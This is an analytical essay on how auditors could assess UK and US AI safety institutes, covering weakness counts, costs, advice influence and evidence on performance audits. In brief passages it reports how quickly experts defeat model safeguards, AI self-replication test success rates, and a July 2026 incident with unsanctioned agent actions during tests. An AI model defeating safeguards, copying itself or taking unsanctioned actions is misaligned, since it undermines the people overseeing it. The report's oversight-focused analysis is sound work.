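The auditor can roughly estimate how many weaknesses remain undiscovered, using the method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose the developers' own testers had found 60 weaknesses in the same models, including 30 of the institute's 90. If the two teams searched independently, the developers probably found about a third of all the weaknesses, just as they found a third of the institute's, which implies a total of 180. Together the teams know about 120, so roughly 60 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to have found the easy ones.

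Attackers can also switch to another model. The AI Security Institute found that an expert needed about 20 minutes to defeat the safeguards of an open-weight model, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed one. In December 2025 it estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in ability. A perfect fix to the best closed model might therefore keep a dangerous ability away from most attackers for less than a year. That delay could still be valuable, because governments and companies can use the time to prepare.

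Many weaknesses would never have led to harm. The institute warns that a model's willingness to answer a forbidden question may not indicate risk, because the answer could be wrong or too technical for a beginner to use. Any danger from the tests themselves, such as the July 2026 incident that UK AISI disclosed, should be subtracted from the estimate of risk removed.

Severity weights would make the count more useful. Outside experts could agree in advance to give 10 points for fixing a serious weakness, 3 for a moderate one and 1 for a minor one. If the institute's 28 lasting fixes addressed 4 serious, 8 moderate and 16 minor weaknesses, it would score 80 points. Another institute whose 28 lasting fixes addressed 1 serious, 3 moderate and 24 minor weaknesses would score 43. Weights would also discourage testers from reporting dozens of trivial flaws to improve their numbers.

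But the weights are opinions. If a serious weakness counted for 100 points instead of 10, the first institute would score 440 and the second 133, a ratio of more than three to one instead of about two to one. The auditor should publish the results under at least two sets of weights and not describe the points as a measure of risk or convert them into lives saved.

### What the institutes actually cost

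The UK institute puts its funding at £66 million a year, but DSIT's annual report lists £240 million for it in the research budget for 2026-27 to 2029-30, an average of £60 million a year. An auditor should find out whether the difference is a cut or is covered by other budgets, and what happened to the money when the institute moved to the Cabinet Office. DSIT's staffing figure of over 100 counts only technical staff.

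Not all of that money pays for tests. For example, the AI Security Institute can distribute more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. Dividing the whole £66 million by the number of lasting fixes would make testing look much too expensive, so the auditor needs to work out what share of staff time and computing goes into testing.

The institute's budget may also leave out some of the cost. The institute has priority access to a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, and the computing it uses may be paid for from another public budget. If the institute in the invented example had used £20 million of free computing for its tests, the true cost would be £44 million, or about £1.57 million for each lasting fix.

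Far fewer figures are available for the American centre. It receives $10 million a year, but NIST doesn't appear to publish the centre's staff numbers or its spending on tests. According to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told lawmakers that it would benefit from more resources. Neither statement is evidence of what the centre achieves with its current budget, and nobody can calculate its cost per fix from public figures.

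If an auditor does arrive at a cost per fix, it would be fairer to compare it with the institute's own figure from the year before than with the rewards AI companies offer outsiders for successful attacks. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI offered up to $25,000 for an attack that would reliably defeat their safeguards against biological misuse, far less than £0.86 million. But those rewards leave out the unpaid time of everyone who fails. The institute also tests unreleased models with their safeguards removed and can brief ministers on secret findings.

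### Whether advice changed a decision

The institute's advice to government needs a separate assessment because no common scale for comparing it with fixes would be credible. A minister who delays a risky policy because of a briefing may prevent more harm than 28 fixes. Officials promised in the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* to use the report to inform policy decisions. Beaumont mentions exercises and briefings to help national security officials and others prepare for new AI capabilities. Neither source gives an example of a decision that changed as a result.

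A government action that follows an institute's test was not necessarily caused by it. In April 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). On 15 April two ministers wrote to business leaders, warning that AI models were starting to do work that used to require rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*). The test may well have prompted the letter. But Anthropic had also publicised the model's hacking ability, so ministers could have learned about it from the press.

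Something similar happened on 30 November, when the institute published the letter from de Zoete and Burnikell to the prime minister. That evening the prime minister's office published *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026), addressed to the committee of MPs who chair the House of Commons select committees. Burnham may have acted on the institute's advice, or his office may have asked for the institute's letter to support something he had already decided to say. An auditor can't tell which from the dates, but should be able to from the drafts and emails.

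The institute and the officials it advises should therefore keep a shared log of important advice. Each entry could record:

- what the institute advised, and on what date
- what officials were planning to recommend before they received it
- what they recommended afterwards, and what the minister decided
- other advice on the same question, for example from the National Cyber Security Centre.

Officials should fill in the second item before they read the advice. The log should also include decisions not to act, because advice that a new model is less dangerous than people feared could save a government from an expensive mistake.

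The auditor can then sort the entries by whether the advice changed the decision, made it happen sooner, supplied reasons for something officials already wanted, or had no visible effect. The main bias is towards recording influence, because the institute wants credit and a minister can use scientific advice to deflect blame if a decision proves unpopular. The auditor should check a random sample of the entries against the original papers.

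### Whether anyone can audit catastrophic risk

Some AI researchers would object that this approach overlooks the disasters that governments set up these institutes largely to prevent, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over AI. These disasters have never happened, so auditors have no past cases to count. An institute that expects an audit may also concentrate on small, countable flaws and neglect the dangers that matter most.

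The objection is right about the last link in the theory of change. Even if an institute halved the chance of a catastrophe from 1% a year to 0.5%, the chance of three years without one would rise only from about 97.0% to 98.5%. An auditor could therefore learn almost nothing from three years without a catastrophe, just as twelve years without an attack showed little about BioWatch. Experts can estimate the probabilities, but an auditor who used those estimates would be reporting the experts' opinions rather than the institute's results.

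Auditors can examine the conditions that would have to exist before a catastrophe. An engineered pandemic involving AI would require a model with dangerous knowledge, safeguards that fail, a person with the intent and laboratory skill to cause harm, and a government that notices too late. An institute can measure the first two and help the government prepare to notice in time. Nuclear inspectors similarly check whether a power station's backup pumps start, so they can assess its safety without waiting for a meltdown.

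The AI Security Institute already measures some of these conditions. It tests models on simplified versions of the tasks an AI system would have to complete to copy itself across the internet. In early 2023 the best model succeeded in less than 5% of its attempts, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The institute warns that success on these tests doesn't guarantee success in the real world, where a system would have to complete many of the tasks in sequence without anyone noticing.

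The institute is not to blame for that rise, because developers built the models. An auditor should ask whether the institute noticed the rise early, whether it told someone who could act, and whether it had decided beforehand what level would justify a warning.

An institute might measure every condition on its list and still miss the real danger because the list leaves it out, and an auditor would probably miss it too. Outside experts should therefore review the list every year, and the auditor should check that the institute spends some of its time on dangers it doesn't yet know how to measure.

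## How often performance audits change what governments do

A legislature that pays for an audit of an AI safety institute will want to know whether anyone is likely to act on it. Evidence on the effects of performance audits comes from audit offices' own figures, surveys of the officials they audit, and a few large studies of audits of local spending.

### What the audit offices report

By the end of fiscal year 2025, federal agencies had implemented 77% of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, short of the 80% target, according to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for that year. GAO also recorded $62.7 billion in financial benefits, or about $68 for every dollar Congress invested in it. In November, GAO announced a similar total for fiscal year 2026, $62.5 billion.

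In Britain, the National Audit Office made 1,716 recommendations in the six years to March 2025. Public bodies accepted or partly accepted 96% of them and have implemented 69%. The office claimed a financial impact of £2.6 billion for 2025, or £24 for every £1 of its net spending.

| | GAO | National Audit Office |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation rate | 77% | 69% |
| Recommendations counted | Those made five years earlier | All those from a six-year period, some only about a year old |
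| Latest financial benefit | $62.5 billion (fiscal year 2026) | £2.6 billion (2025) |
| Benefit for each dollar or pound spent | $68 (fiscal year 2025) | £24 |
| Who decides how much credit to claim | GAO staff | A panel of senior NAO staff |

British departments have had less time to carry out the newer recommendations, so the two implementation rates are not comparable. Departments are still working on 401 of the 1,716. Another 137, or 8% of the total, are neither implemented nor in progress.

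GAO reported that agencies had implemented 77% of its recommendations in fiscal year 2025, up from 70% in fiscal year 2024. Both figures describe recommendations made in fiscal year 2020, but GAO calculated the first rate after four years and the second after five. It extended the period because agencies were taking longer to act. The increase therefore reflects what agencies did in the fifth year, and doesn't mean they have become more responsive.

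GAO's definition is fairly strict in other ways. GAO counts a recommendation only when the agency has fully implemented it. GAO staff must verify what the agency did, and a senior executive and a central quality office then review their conclusion. An agency's acceptance of a recommendation is much weaker evidence of change, because the agency can accept it without doing anything, as the BioWatch audit showed.

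### How auditors calculate the savings

To claim a financial benefit, GAO staff must show that Congress or an agency has acted, that GAO's work helped to cause the action, and how much money the action saved after costs. The estimate usually comes from someone else, such as the agency or the Congressional Budget Office, but GAO itself decides whether its work deserves credit. It can generally count up to five years of savings from one action. A senior manager approves claims below $100 million, and the quality office approves larger ones. Two former GAO employees, rehired by the office, also review claims of $500 million or more.

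The National Audit Office adjusts the savings it claims to account for other influences. Suppose a department saves £100 million after an audit. The office claims all of it if the department wouldn't otherwise have acted, £50 million if the audit encouraged the department to act on something it may already have known about, and £25 million if the audit only added momentum to existing work. GAO's published method includes no similar scale. The British approach is better, but the top rate produces a claim twice as large as the next, and choosing between them requires judging what officials would have done without the audit.

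The audited body confirms that the data and calculations are reasonable. A panel of senior NAO staff then decides whether the audit caused the benefit and what share to claim. A non-executive member of the NAO's board checks that the panel is working properly. The NAO's external auditor, Crowe, also reviews the figures and has concluded that the NAO followed its own principles. These checks are useful for catching arithmetic errors but much less so for establishing what would have happened without the audit, because an accountant can't look that up.

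One of the largest British claims of audit impact depends heavily on what would have happened without the auditor's advice. Between 2022 and 2024, the government ran eight schemes to help people with energy bills and lost an estimated 0.7% of the money to fraud and error, compared with 4.6% in the pandemic grant schemes for businesses. The government had used the NAO's published advice on preventing fraud in emergency schemes. The NAO estimated what the losses would have been at a rate similar to that of the pandemic schemes and valued its impact at £443 million. The advice probably helped, but officials also had recent experience of the pandemic schemes, and the NAO acknowledges that the two sets of schemes are not precisely comparable.

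The Treasury outright rejected two of the claims, which together are worth about £635 million, almost a quarter of the total. They concern cuts to tax reliefs for entrepreneurs and for companies doing research. The Treasury and the tax authority objected that the savings came from policy changes that Parliament had made by law. The NAO replied that it and the Committee of Public Accounts had recommended evaluating these reliefs, and that this work informed the changes. Without the two claims, the return would be about £18 for every £1, still above the NAO's target of £15.

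Neither side's position is unreasonable, and the same dispute could arise over audits of AI safety institutes. If Parliament gave the AI Security Institute legal powers a year after a critical audit, the auditors could fairly say that they had contributed. But the MPs who had already recommended those powers, the ministers who drafted the bill, and any scandal over a developer's refusal to share a model would have contributed too, and nobody could calculate how much of the change was due to the audit.

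### Where the money comes from

About three-quarters of the NAO's £2.6 billion came from tax, fraud and benefit payments. GAO's total depends on a few very large items. In fiscal year 2026, the four largest that GAO listed, including $16.1 billion from a change to Medicaid rules, made up more than half of the total. GAO's return on each dollar also varies a lot; it was $93 in 2021 and $68 in 2025, and averaged $116 over ten years.

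An AI safety institute is too small for an audit to produce savings on this scale. Even if an audit led ministers to close the UK institute, that would save £66 million a year, less than 3% of the savings the NAO claimed for 2025. Legislators shouldn't judge an audit of the institute a failure because it doesn't return £24 for every £1 spent.

Most of the benefits of auditing an AI safety institute would be what GAO calls "other benefits", which are improvements it can't value in money. GAO recorded 1,295 of these in fiscal year 2025, almost half of them in public safety and security. One came from an audit of the US Navy, which wanted to use sensors and data to predict when equipment would need maintenance. GAO found in 2022 that the Navy had no comprehensive plan for doing this and no office in charge. The Navy has since written the plans and named the office, and GAO counts this as a benefit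 because it could reduce costs, though the maintenance itself may not have improved yet.

### Why an implemented recommendation may change little

Like the Navy's plans, many of the things auditors recommend are outputs. A body can write a strategy, appoint a responsible official and set up a database without improving its results. The American airport security agency carried out nearly all of GAO's early recommendations on behaviour detection without finding out whether the programme worked.

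The same could easily happen at an AI institute. Suppose auditors recommend that it keep a register of developers' replies to its reports. The institute sets one up within a month, and the developers reply to every report with "under review". The auditors can record the recommendation as implemented even though nobody has fixed any of the weaknesses in those reports.

Reported savings can also mislead. GAO reported in 2024 that the Navy had started building a new class of frigate before finishing the design, which delayed the first six ships. Congress then gave the programme $1.037 billion less than requested for 2025, the cost of one ship, and GAO recorded this as a financial benefit. Postponing a ship with an unfinished design was probably sensible, but the savings figure doesn't account for the country having one fewer ship on order.

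Some recommendations describe what an agency was already going to do. Others have an effect even though the agency rejects them, as later happened with behaviour detection. An implementation rate overstates the auditors' influence in the first case and understates it in the second.

The implementation rate also gives every recommendation the same weight. ExecutiveGov reports that the Department of Homeland Security has implemented 86% of GAO's older recommendations, well above the government-wide average. In May 2025 GAO identified 39 priority recommendations for the department. By July 2026 the department had implemented five of them, and GAO had closed two more because they no longer applied.

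That contrast arises partly because GAO chooses its priorities from recommendations that are still open, after departments have dealt with the easy ones. The department also had only 14 months to act on the list. Even so, five out of 39 is a better guide than 86% to how quickly a department acts on its auditors' most important open recommendations.

Congress is slow as well. Since 2000, GAO has asked it to consider more than 1,150 changes, mostly to laws. Nearly 80% of these are closed, but 277 were still open in April 2026, according to GAO. GAO also closes some proposals because it has given up on them, so the share that Congress adopted is lower.

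### Three ways to use an audit

Researchers who study audits often distinguish between kinds of use, an idea they take from the American sociologist Carol Weiss, who wrote in the 1970s about how policymakers use social science. The first kind is direct use, when a body does what a report recommends. For example, an institute might start retesting fixes because auditors told it to.

An audit can change how people think even when no recommendation is carried out. For example, ministers might read that few of the reported weaknesses led to lasting fixes and stop quoting the number of weaknesses in speeches. The institute's managers would then know that the number of lasting fixes matters. When few politicians understand the subject, this may be an audit's most valuable effect, but it is also the hardest to trace because people rarely remember where they got an idea.

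The third kind is political use, when people quote an audit to support what they already wanted. An MP who wants to give the UK institute legal powers could quote a finding that it can't show it has reduced risk, and so could a developer who wants fewer tests. Political use can do some good, because an opposition party can use a good audit to make a minister answer a question. But anyone who measures influence by counting mentions in debates will include a lot of political use.

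Implementation rates measure only the direct use of audit recommendations. The NAO's annual surveys partly measure changes in thinking. In these surveys, 72% of senior officials in the bodies it audits agreed that the NAO helps to bring about beneficial change. Among MPs, 64% agreed that it engages with them effectively to influence such change, below the target of 70%. Independent researchers have also relied mostly on surveys.

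### What audited officials tell researchers

*The Impact of Performance Audits*, a 2011 review by Van Loocke and Put, reported that existing research generally found audits had some influence, but the amount varied widely. Much of that research consisted of case studies of a few audits, and researchers defined impact in different ways, so the results were hard to combine.

Several larger surveys followed. Danielle Morin (2014) surveyed about 100 managers in Canadian federal and provincial bodies that had a performance audit between 2001 and 2011. Their view of the auditors' influence was broadly positive. A similar Belgian survey by Desmedt, Morin and colleagues (2017) covered the national audit office's work on the federal administration from 2005 to 2010 and found a fairly modest influence.

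Raudla, Taro and colleagues (2016) surveyed officials in Estonia who had dealt with performance auditors and found that a majority considered the audits useful. Kristin Reichborn-Kjennerud reached a similar result in Norway, in a series of studies using a survey of about 350 civil servants. Many of these civil servants also reported making changes after an audit. They tended to find an audit more useful when they agreed with its conclusions.

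Officials in four countries mostly had something good to say about their auditors, which is encouraging because auditors are there to criticise them. But these are opinions, and officials have reasons to shade them in either direction. Managers may exaggerate the changes to look responsive, or play down the auditors' role to claim the changes as their own idea. People who left after a damaging audit are unlikely to get the questionnaire. None of the surveys could compare audited bodies with similar unaudited ones.

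GAO reports that it delivered 98% of its products to Congress on time, based on a survey of congressional staff. The survey's response rate was about 2%, and a rate that low can make the results almost meaningless. Staff who were annoyed by a late report may have been more likely than others to reply, or may not have replied at all.

### What goes with more influence

Across these surveys, officials tended to report more useful audits, or more changes, in four circumstances:

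- They thought the auditors were competent and the report was good.
- The auditors discussed their findings with them and listened to objections.
- The press covered the audit.
- Members of parliament took an interest in it.

The first two may partly reflect one opinion. An official who liked the auditors will probably rate the report highly, remember the conversations as open and call the audit useful in the same questionnaire. Auditors can also become popular by recommending only what the body already wanted to do. Press coverage has a different problem, because journalists prefer to report serious failures, which a government might have fixed anyway.

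The associations are still plausible, and they match the earlier cases. The airport security agency produced its evidence on behaviour detection only under pressure from Congress. In Britain, MPs followed up the audit of the government's cyber defences with a hearing, and the government published a Cyber Action Plan in January 2026, a year after the audit. That is fast by the standards of performance audit. The National Audit Office says its report informed the plan, in which the government promised to report twice a year on its progress with the recommendations.

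An AI institute's staff may doubt the quality of an audit even if it meets formal standards. Outside reviewers found that 19 of the 20 value-for-money reports they examined met the required standards, according to the National Audit Office, yet only 72% of senior officials rated this work as good, compared with 91% for the office's financial audits. The institute's technical staff know far more about AI than most auditors, and they may dismiss a whole report if it gets one detail of a model test wrong. Bringing in outside experts can therefore make an audit more influential as well as more accurate.

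Legislative interest in audit work has recently risen in Britain and fallen in the United States. The NAO supported 57 sessions of the Committee of Public Accounts in 2025-26, up from 37 the year before. GAO's senior staff testified to Congress 46 times in fiscal year 2025, about half as often as planned, and 47 times in 2026. GAO attributes the 2025 shortfall partly to committees holding fewer hearings. GAO is itself under pressure, and an American audit of the AI centre would also have to compete for fewer hearings.

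### Indonesian roads and Brazilian mayors

The strongest evidence that audits change behaviour comes from local government. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Normally a village had about a 4% chance of a central government audit. Olken arranged for a random group to be told before construction that they would certainly be audited.

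To measure theft independently of the auditors, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to see how much material the builders had used. Olken's team also asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. They then compared their estimate of what each road should have cost with the village's reported spending.

In villages without the extra audits, roughly 28% of the reported spending was missing. The certainty of an audit reduced this by about 8 percentage points, so about a fifth of the money still disappeared. Villages that expected an audit also gave more project jobs to relatives of the officials in charge, perhaps because auditors find it harder to object to nepotism than to missing gravel. Olken also tested inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but this had little effect on average.

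A larger test comes from Brazil, where in 2003 the federal government began holding public lotteries to choose which municipalities to audit for misuse of federal funds. Some were drawn twice. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compares municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. Because the lottery determined which group each municipality was in, the two groups should otherwise have been similar.

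An earlier audit reduced corruption by 8% and made later legal action, such as a conviction or a police operation, about 20% more likely. The researchers concluded that mayors and officials behaved better mainly because they had become more afraid of legal punishment, and less because they feared losing votes.

Voters did make political use of the audits, however. In an earlier study of the same programme, Ferraz and Finan (2008) found that mayors whose audits revealed corruption did worse at the next election, especially in places with a local radio station to spread the news.

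The effects of audits may not last. Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe (2016) studied audits of municipalities in Puerto Rico and found much less corruption where an audit report was due to come out shortly before an election. But in later audits, those municipalities were no less corrupt than others. The researchers recommended continuing the audits and publishing the reports when voters are paying attention.

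### Why these results say little about effectiveness

These audits mainly looked for stolen money and broken rules. A kilometre of road needs a certain amount of gravel, so a missing lorryload is evidence against somebody, who may go to prison. The officials responsible usually know they are doing wrong and can stop. Most performance audits involve no theft. The audited body may be achieving little because its task is hard, its powers are weak or its theory of change is wrong, and fear of an auditor doesn't fix any of these problems.

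In another Brazilian experiment, federal auditors told a random group of municipalities that their chance of an audit had risen by about 20 percentage points (Zamboni and Litschig 2018, *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*). Irregularities in local purchasing fell, but surveys of people who received basic health care showed no sign that its quality had improved.

More recent causal research, also on purchasing, found that audits changed behaviour in an unintended way. Chilean public bodies used fewer competitive auctions after an audit, because auctions have more rules and so gave auditors more to criticise (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024).

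Economists could measure an 8% fall in Brazil because the lotteries covered many hundreds of municipalities. Britain has only one AI safety institute, so even if an audit improved it greatly, researchers would have no other British institute to compare it with.

Audit offices could learn more about their own influence. GAO writes to the heads of agencies about its priority recommendations, and presumably many others only just miss the list. If it chose at random which of these borderline recommendations to include, it could see within a few years whether the letters make agencies act sooner. This would be better evidence of influence than another survey, though it wouldn't show whether the recommendations were good.

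The Indonesian villages stole less because they knew in advance that an audit was certain, and they did so before the auditors had reported anything. An institute's managers may likewise log developers' replies and retest old fixes if they know that auditors will ask for those records in 18 months. Parliament could get some of this benefit just by announcing the audit early. This should work best for record-keeping and declarations of interest, where staff already know what they ought to do.

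### What critics of an institute can expect

Some critics want quick answers to major policy questions, such as whether an institute should be able to stop the release of a dangerous model, but the evidence on audits is least encouraging for these questions. Surveys mostly concern changes inside the audited body, and experiments concern money. Evidence that audits change major policies tends to consist of case histories and disputed claims, like the one about British tax reliefs.

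Governments are also often slow to act on audits. GAO now waits five years before it calculates an implementation rate, and no AI safety institute has existed for that long. The government wound down behaviour detection seven years after GAO first criticised it. After 19 months, long enough for developers to release several generations of models, federal agencies had carried out only a few of GAO's recommendations on even a simple record-keeping task, listing their own AI projects.

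An urgent safety problem therefore shouldn't wait for an audit. After the July 2026 incident, the UK institute stopped the tests and tightened its controls without an auditor recommending it. If it had refused to act, a minister could have ordered a pause, or a committee could have called the directors to a hearing within days.

Performance audit is better suited to slower questions about whether the institute records what developers do, whether fixes last and whether its advice reaches ministers. Auditors can recommend changes that the institute's managers have the power to make within months. On larger questions, such as whether Britain needs a law on access to models, auditors can do little more than supply facts, and the research gives no reason to expect an audit to settle them.

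An audit could be worthwhile even if its influence were modest, because it costs little compared with the institute. Dividing the NAO's net cost of £110 million by the 61 value-for-money reports it published in 2025-26 gives £1.8 million per report. The real figure must be much lower, since the money also pays for hundreds of financial audits. Even £1.8 million is less than 3% of what the institute spends in a year, so an audit that led it to drop one useless series of tests might pay for itself.

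## Reporting findings, following them up and avoiding distortion

Auditors have to write a report that the institute accepts as accurate and that somebody acts on. British and American auditors both check the facts with the audited body, reach a verdict, make recommendations and publish. The two countries differ more after publication. In Britain, MPs usually question officials about the report, while in the United States the auditors do most of the follow-up themselves.

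### Checking the facts

After finishing their analysis, GAO's auditors hold an exit conference, where agency officials confirm that the main facts are current, correct and complete. Under the protocols in GAO (2019), the auditors may mention possible recommendations there but don't provide them in writing. The agency later receives a draft and generally has 7 to 30 days to comment. GAO expects the agency to take a single position, with reasons for any disagreement, so one office shouldn't accept a finding that another rejects. GAO usually prints written comments in an appendix, and if it still disagrees with them, it explains why in the report.

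The UK's National Audit Office also goes through its drafts with departments to try to agree the facts before publication, so that MPs can spend the hearing on what went wrong rather than on whose figures are right. But a department may bargain over the tone as well as the facts. Auditors should therefore log each change they make and the reason for it, as they would expect an institute to do when a developer comments on a draft.

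Even a simple count needs care. UK AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in the July 2026 incident, but they happened in 10 test runs, and the institute describes them as a few connected behaviours. A draft that reported "19 incidents" would give technical staff an easy reason to dismiss the rest of the report. Developers can also catch mistakes, and an auditor could show a company only the passages about its own models.

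Secret material can slow this stage down a lot. In the US the agency, not GAO, decides which parts of a draft are classified or sensitive. The Defense Department gave GAO comments on 82 reports between May and November 2024. It took 42 days on average, although GAO generally allows it 30, and 182 days for one report. The NSA, which gives feedback on the American centre's tests, is part of that department. Auditors should therefore put anything based on NSA papers in a separate annex from the start, so that a dispute over the annex is less likely to delay the public report.

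### The verdict and the recommendations

The NAO's *What is a value for money study* (2016) defines good value for money as making the best use of resources to achieve what a body was meant to achieve. A first audit of an institute could rarely conclude simply that it does or does not meet this definition. The audit might find that the institute tests models well and reports weaknesses promptly, but cannot show value for money because it has not recorded whether fixes last. This is more useful than calling the results "mixed" because it shows managers what to change.

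A weak recommendation might read:

*The institute should strengthen its engagement with developers to improve the remediation of weaknesses.*

The institute could accept this the same day and claim to have carried it out after one extra meeting. Nobody in particular has to do anything by any particular date. A stronger version would be:

*By 30 June 2027, the institute's director should record the developer's answer to every serious weakness reported since 1 January: already fixed, will fix by a stated date, or will not fix, with reasons. For each claimed fix, the director should also record the result of a retest. The recommendation is complete when the auditor picks 20 entries at random and finds at least 18 in order. An entry also counts if it shows that the developer refused to answer.*

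The fixed list of answers stops a developer from replying "under review" indefinitely. The last sentence is needed because the director can ask a company for an answer but can't force it to give one. If a quarter of the entries were incomplete, the institute would have only about a 9% chance of passing the random check, which requires at least 18 complete entries out of 20.

Real recommendations often fall between the two. In UK Parliament's *Government services*, MPs told the Treasury and the Government Finance Function to set out "concrete ways" for departments to record what their services cost, and set a limit of six months. The recommendation has named owners and a time limit, but it isn't quite clear whether the limit applies to the Treasury's guidance or to the departments' records. It also has no test of completion, so the Treasury could argue that almost any guidance was concrete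 enough.

### What happens after publication in Britain

The UK government's *Parliamentary scrutiny of public spending* (2015) describes the British process. After the NAO publishes a value-for-money report, the Committee of Public Accounts holds a public hearing, mainly with accounting officers, the senior officials who answer personally to Parliament for their departments' spending. For the AI Security Institute, that official would now come from the Cabinet Office. The committee then publishes its own report, and the government replies in a Treasury Minute. Twice a year, the government reports its progress on the recommendations it accepted.

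A Treasury Minute states whether the government agrees with each recommendation and usually gives a target date. In a reply on local buses in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes*, the government agreed with the committee and set a target of April 2026. The Department for Transport planned to publish a summary of its vision for bus services and the outcomes it wanted by then. MPs can easily check whether the department met that deadline, but it could do so without improving bus services.

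The later checks do cover old promises. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes Progress Report* still lists two reports from the 2017–19 session with outstanding recommendations, one on military housing and one on loans for home buyers. But the progress reports are the government's own account of what it has done, so MPs who want to know whether an AI institute's fixes have lasted should ask the NAO to check.

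### What happens in the United States

An American agency must send Congress and GAO a written statement of what it has done, or plans to do, about GAO's recommendations. It has 180 days to do this, up from 60 before the law changed around the start of 2019. GAO then asks for documents and verifies the agency's claims. Except for those the agency considers classified or sensitive, GAO keeps open recommendations in a public database that anyone can search by agency or congressional committee.

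Committees may hold a hearing but often don't. If a problem needs a new law, GAO addresses a "matter for congressional consideration" to Congress. In an audit of the AI centre, GAO might suggest that Congress consider setting up the centre by law or requiring developers to respond to the centre's reports. The NAO has no direct equivalent because it does not question policy objectives. In Britain, such a proposal would have to come from MPs.

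The American system is weaker on deadlines. In 2024 the House Appropriations Committee asked for a pilot project to set time frames for GAO's new recommendations. Twenty months later there was no evidence that the pilot had happened, according to *Congress should conduct oversight of GAO during its leadership transition*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation. An audit of an AI institute should include deadlines, as in Britain, and have auditors verify the result, as in the United States.

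### Audits are slower than models

The NAO reported in 2016 that its studies generally took three to 12 months from start to publication. GAO's *The Report Process* gives no total, but the design stage alone typically takes about three months. GAO typically issues its report about 14 days after the agency comments, and the members of Congress who requested the work can delay its release for up to 30 more days. GAO's review of federal AI requirements lasted from November 2024 to September 2025, although it mostly required reading published laws and orders. An audit that needed secret test files and developers' emails would probably take longer.

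Developers move much faster. Anthropic released three versions of Claude Mythos (Preview, 5 and 5.1) between April and early September 2026, roughly one every two and a half months. At that rate, it would release one version during a three-month audit and about five during a year-long one.

The government's reply takes longer still. The NAO published a report on the asylum system in December 2025, and the Committee of Public Accounts published its own on 5 June 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes*. A note in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) says the government normally has two months to respond to a committee's report. An AI audit that followed the same path would take 11 to 20 months from the start of the study to the government's reply, enough time for four to eight new versions of Mythos.

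Some findings go out of date faster than others. If developers ignored a third of an institute's warnings last year, that is still worth knowing after two new models have been released. But a finding that the institute gave its agents too little computing time may be out of date before the auditors have cleared it. A full audit should therefore concentrate on how the institute works, and faster methods should cover particular models and events.

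### Faster ways to check

The NAO does investigations, which establish the facts about a problem without fully judging value for money. One of them, *Investigation into government funded inquiries*, shows why a public inquiry is a poor alternative. The 26 inquiries that had finished since 2005 took 40 months on average and cost at least £239 million in total. The NAO could investigate a narrow question about an AI institute, such as which models it saw before release this year. Readers would have to judge for themselves whether the answer was good enough.

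In a rolling audit, the auditors would stay in place and examine one part of the institute's work at a time, perhaps access in spring and retests in autumn. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has adopted a similar model for its AI inquiry, which will stay open as individual pieces of work finish. The committee plans to track recommendations and return to unanswered questions. But auditors who spend years with the same staff can become too sympathetic to them, so the audit office should change the team regularly.

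A cheaper option is a standing data request, under which the institute would send the auditor the same dozen or so figures every quarter, including models requested, models received, weaknesses reported and answers from developers. Parliament could then get some information without arranging a meeting, which has proved difficult. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter of 7 September to the institute's director, Byrne (2026) complained that the committee had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for a response. The institute then proposed a date in the parliamentary recess. It was dealing with the July incident for much of that time, which may explain the delay, but the incident also gave MPs more reason to want answers.

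Some events should automatically make auditors consider an investigation. These could include a test that affects outsiders, a developer releasing a major model without showing it to the institute, or a serious weakness that remains open after 90 days. The auditor could promise to decide within ten working days whether to investigate. Parliament and the auditor should agree on the triggers in advance, because a decision made during a dispute will look like a punishment or a favour.

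Two of these triggers would have applied in 2026, one to the incident that the institute disclosed on 4 August and the other to the release of Mythos 5.1 by 9 September. A three-month investigation of the incident would have ended in early November, about a month after the institute announced that it could resume most of its tests. That would have been too late to influence the restart, but the auditors could have checked whether the new controls worked. Parliament depends on ministers and the institute's managers for any faster account of an incident or release.

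The quarterly figures and the triggers are the most useful of these and the easiest to start. A full audit about every three years could then examine the questions the figures raise.

### How accountability can make the work worse

People change what they do when they know how they will be judged, but their work doesn't always improve. Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing had spread through British public life without much evidence that it worked. Auditors often examined a body's systems of control instead of its work, and their reports reassured readers more than they informed them. Power wrote that a body could respond by producing paperwork for the auditors and carrying on as before, or by letting the auditors' priorities take over its work.

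At an AI institute, a compliance team might write immaculate files for tests that the researchers ran carelessly, or the researchers might avoid investigating strange, open-ended dangers because a routine test is easier to document. A system-based audit suits a young institute in most ways, but it is also the kind most open to Power's criticism. Power argues from examples, so the book can't show how often audits do this kind of damage, but it gives auditors a good reason to watch some tests as well as read about them.

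In *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (2002), Sandra van Thiel and Frans Leeuw describe a narrower problem, in which a performance indicator loses its connection with actual performance over time. Staff may learn to raise the score without doing better work, or everyone may improve until the indicator no longer separates good performers from bad ones. A body may therefore be doing better or worse than its figures suggest.

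The number of models tested already looks like a poor indicator of how much work the UK institute does or how well it does it. Narayan told Parliament in October 2025 that it had tested over 30 models, and its department's annual report for 2025-26 still put the figure at more than 30, although the institute had obviously kept working in between.

### Ambulances that arrived just in time

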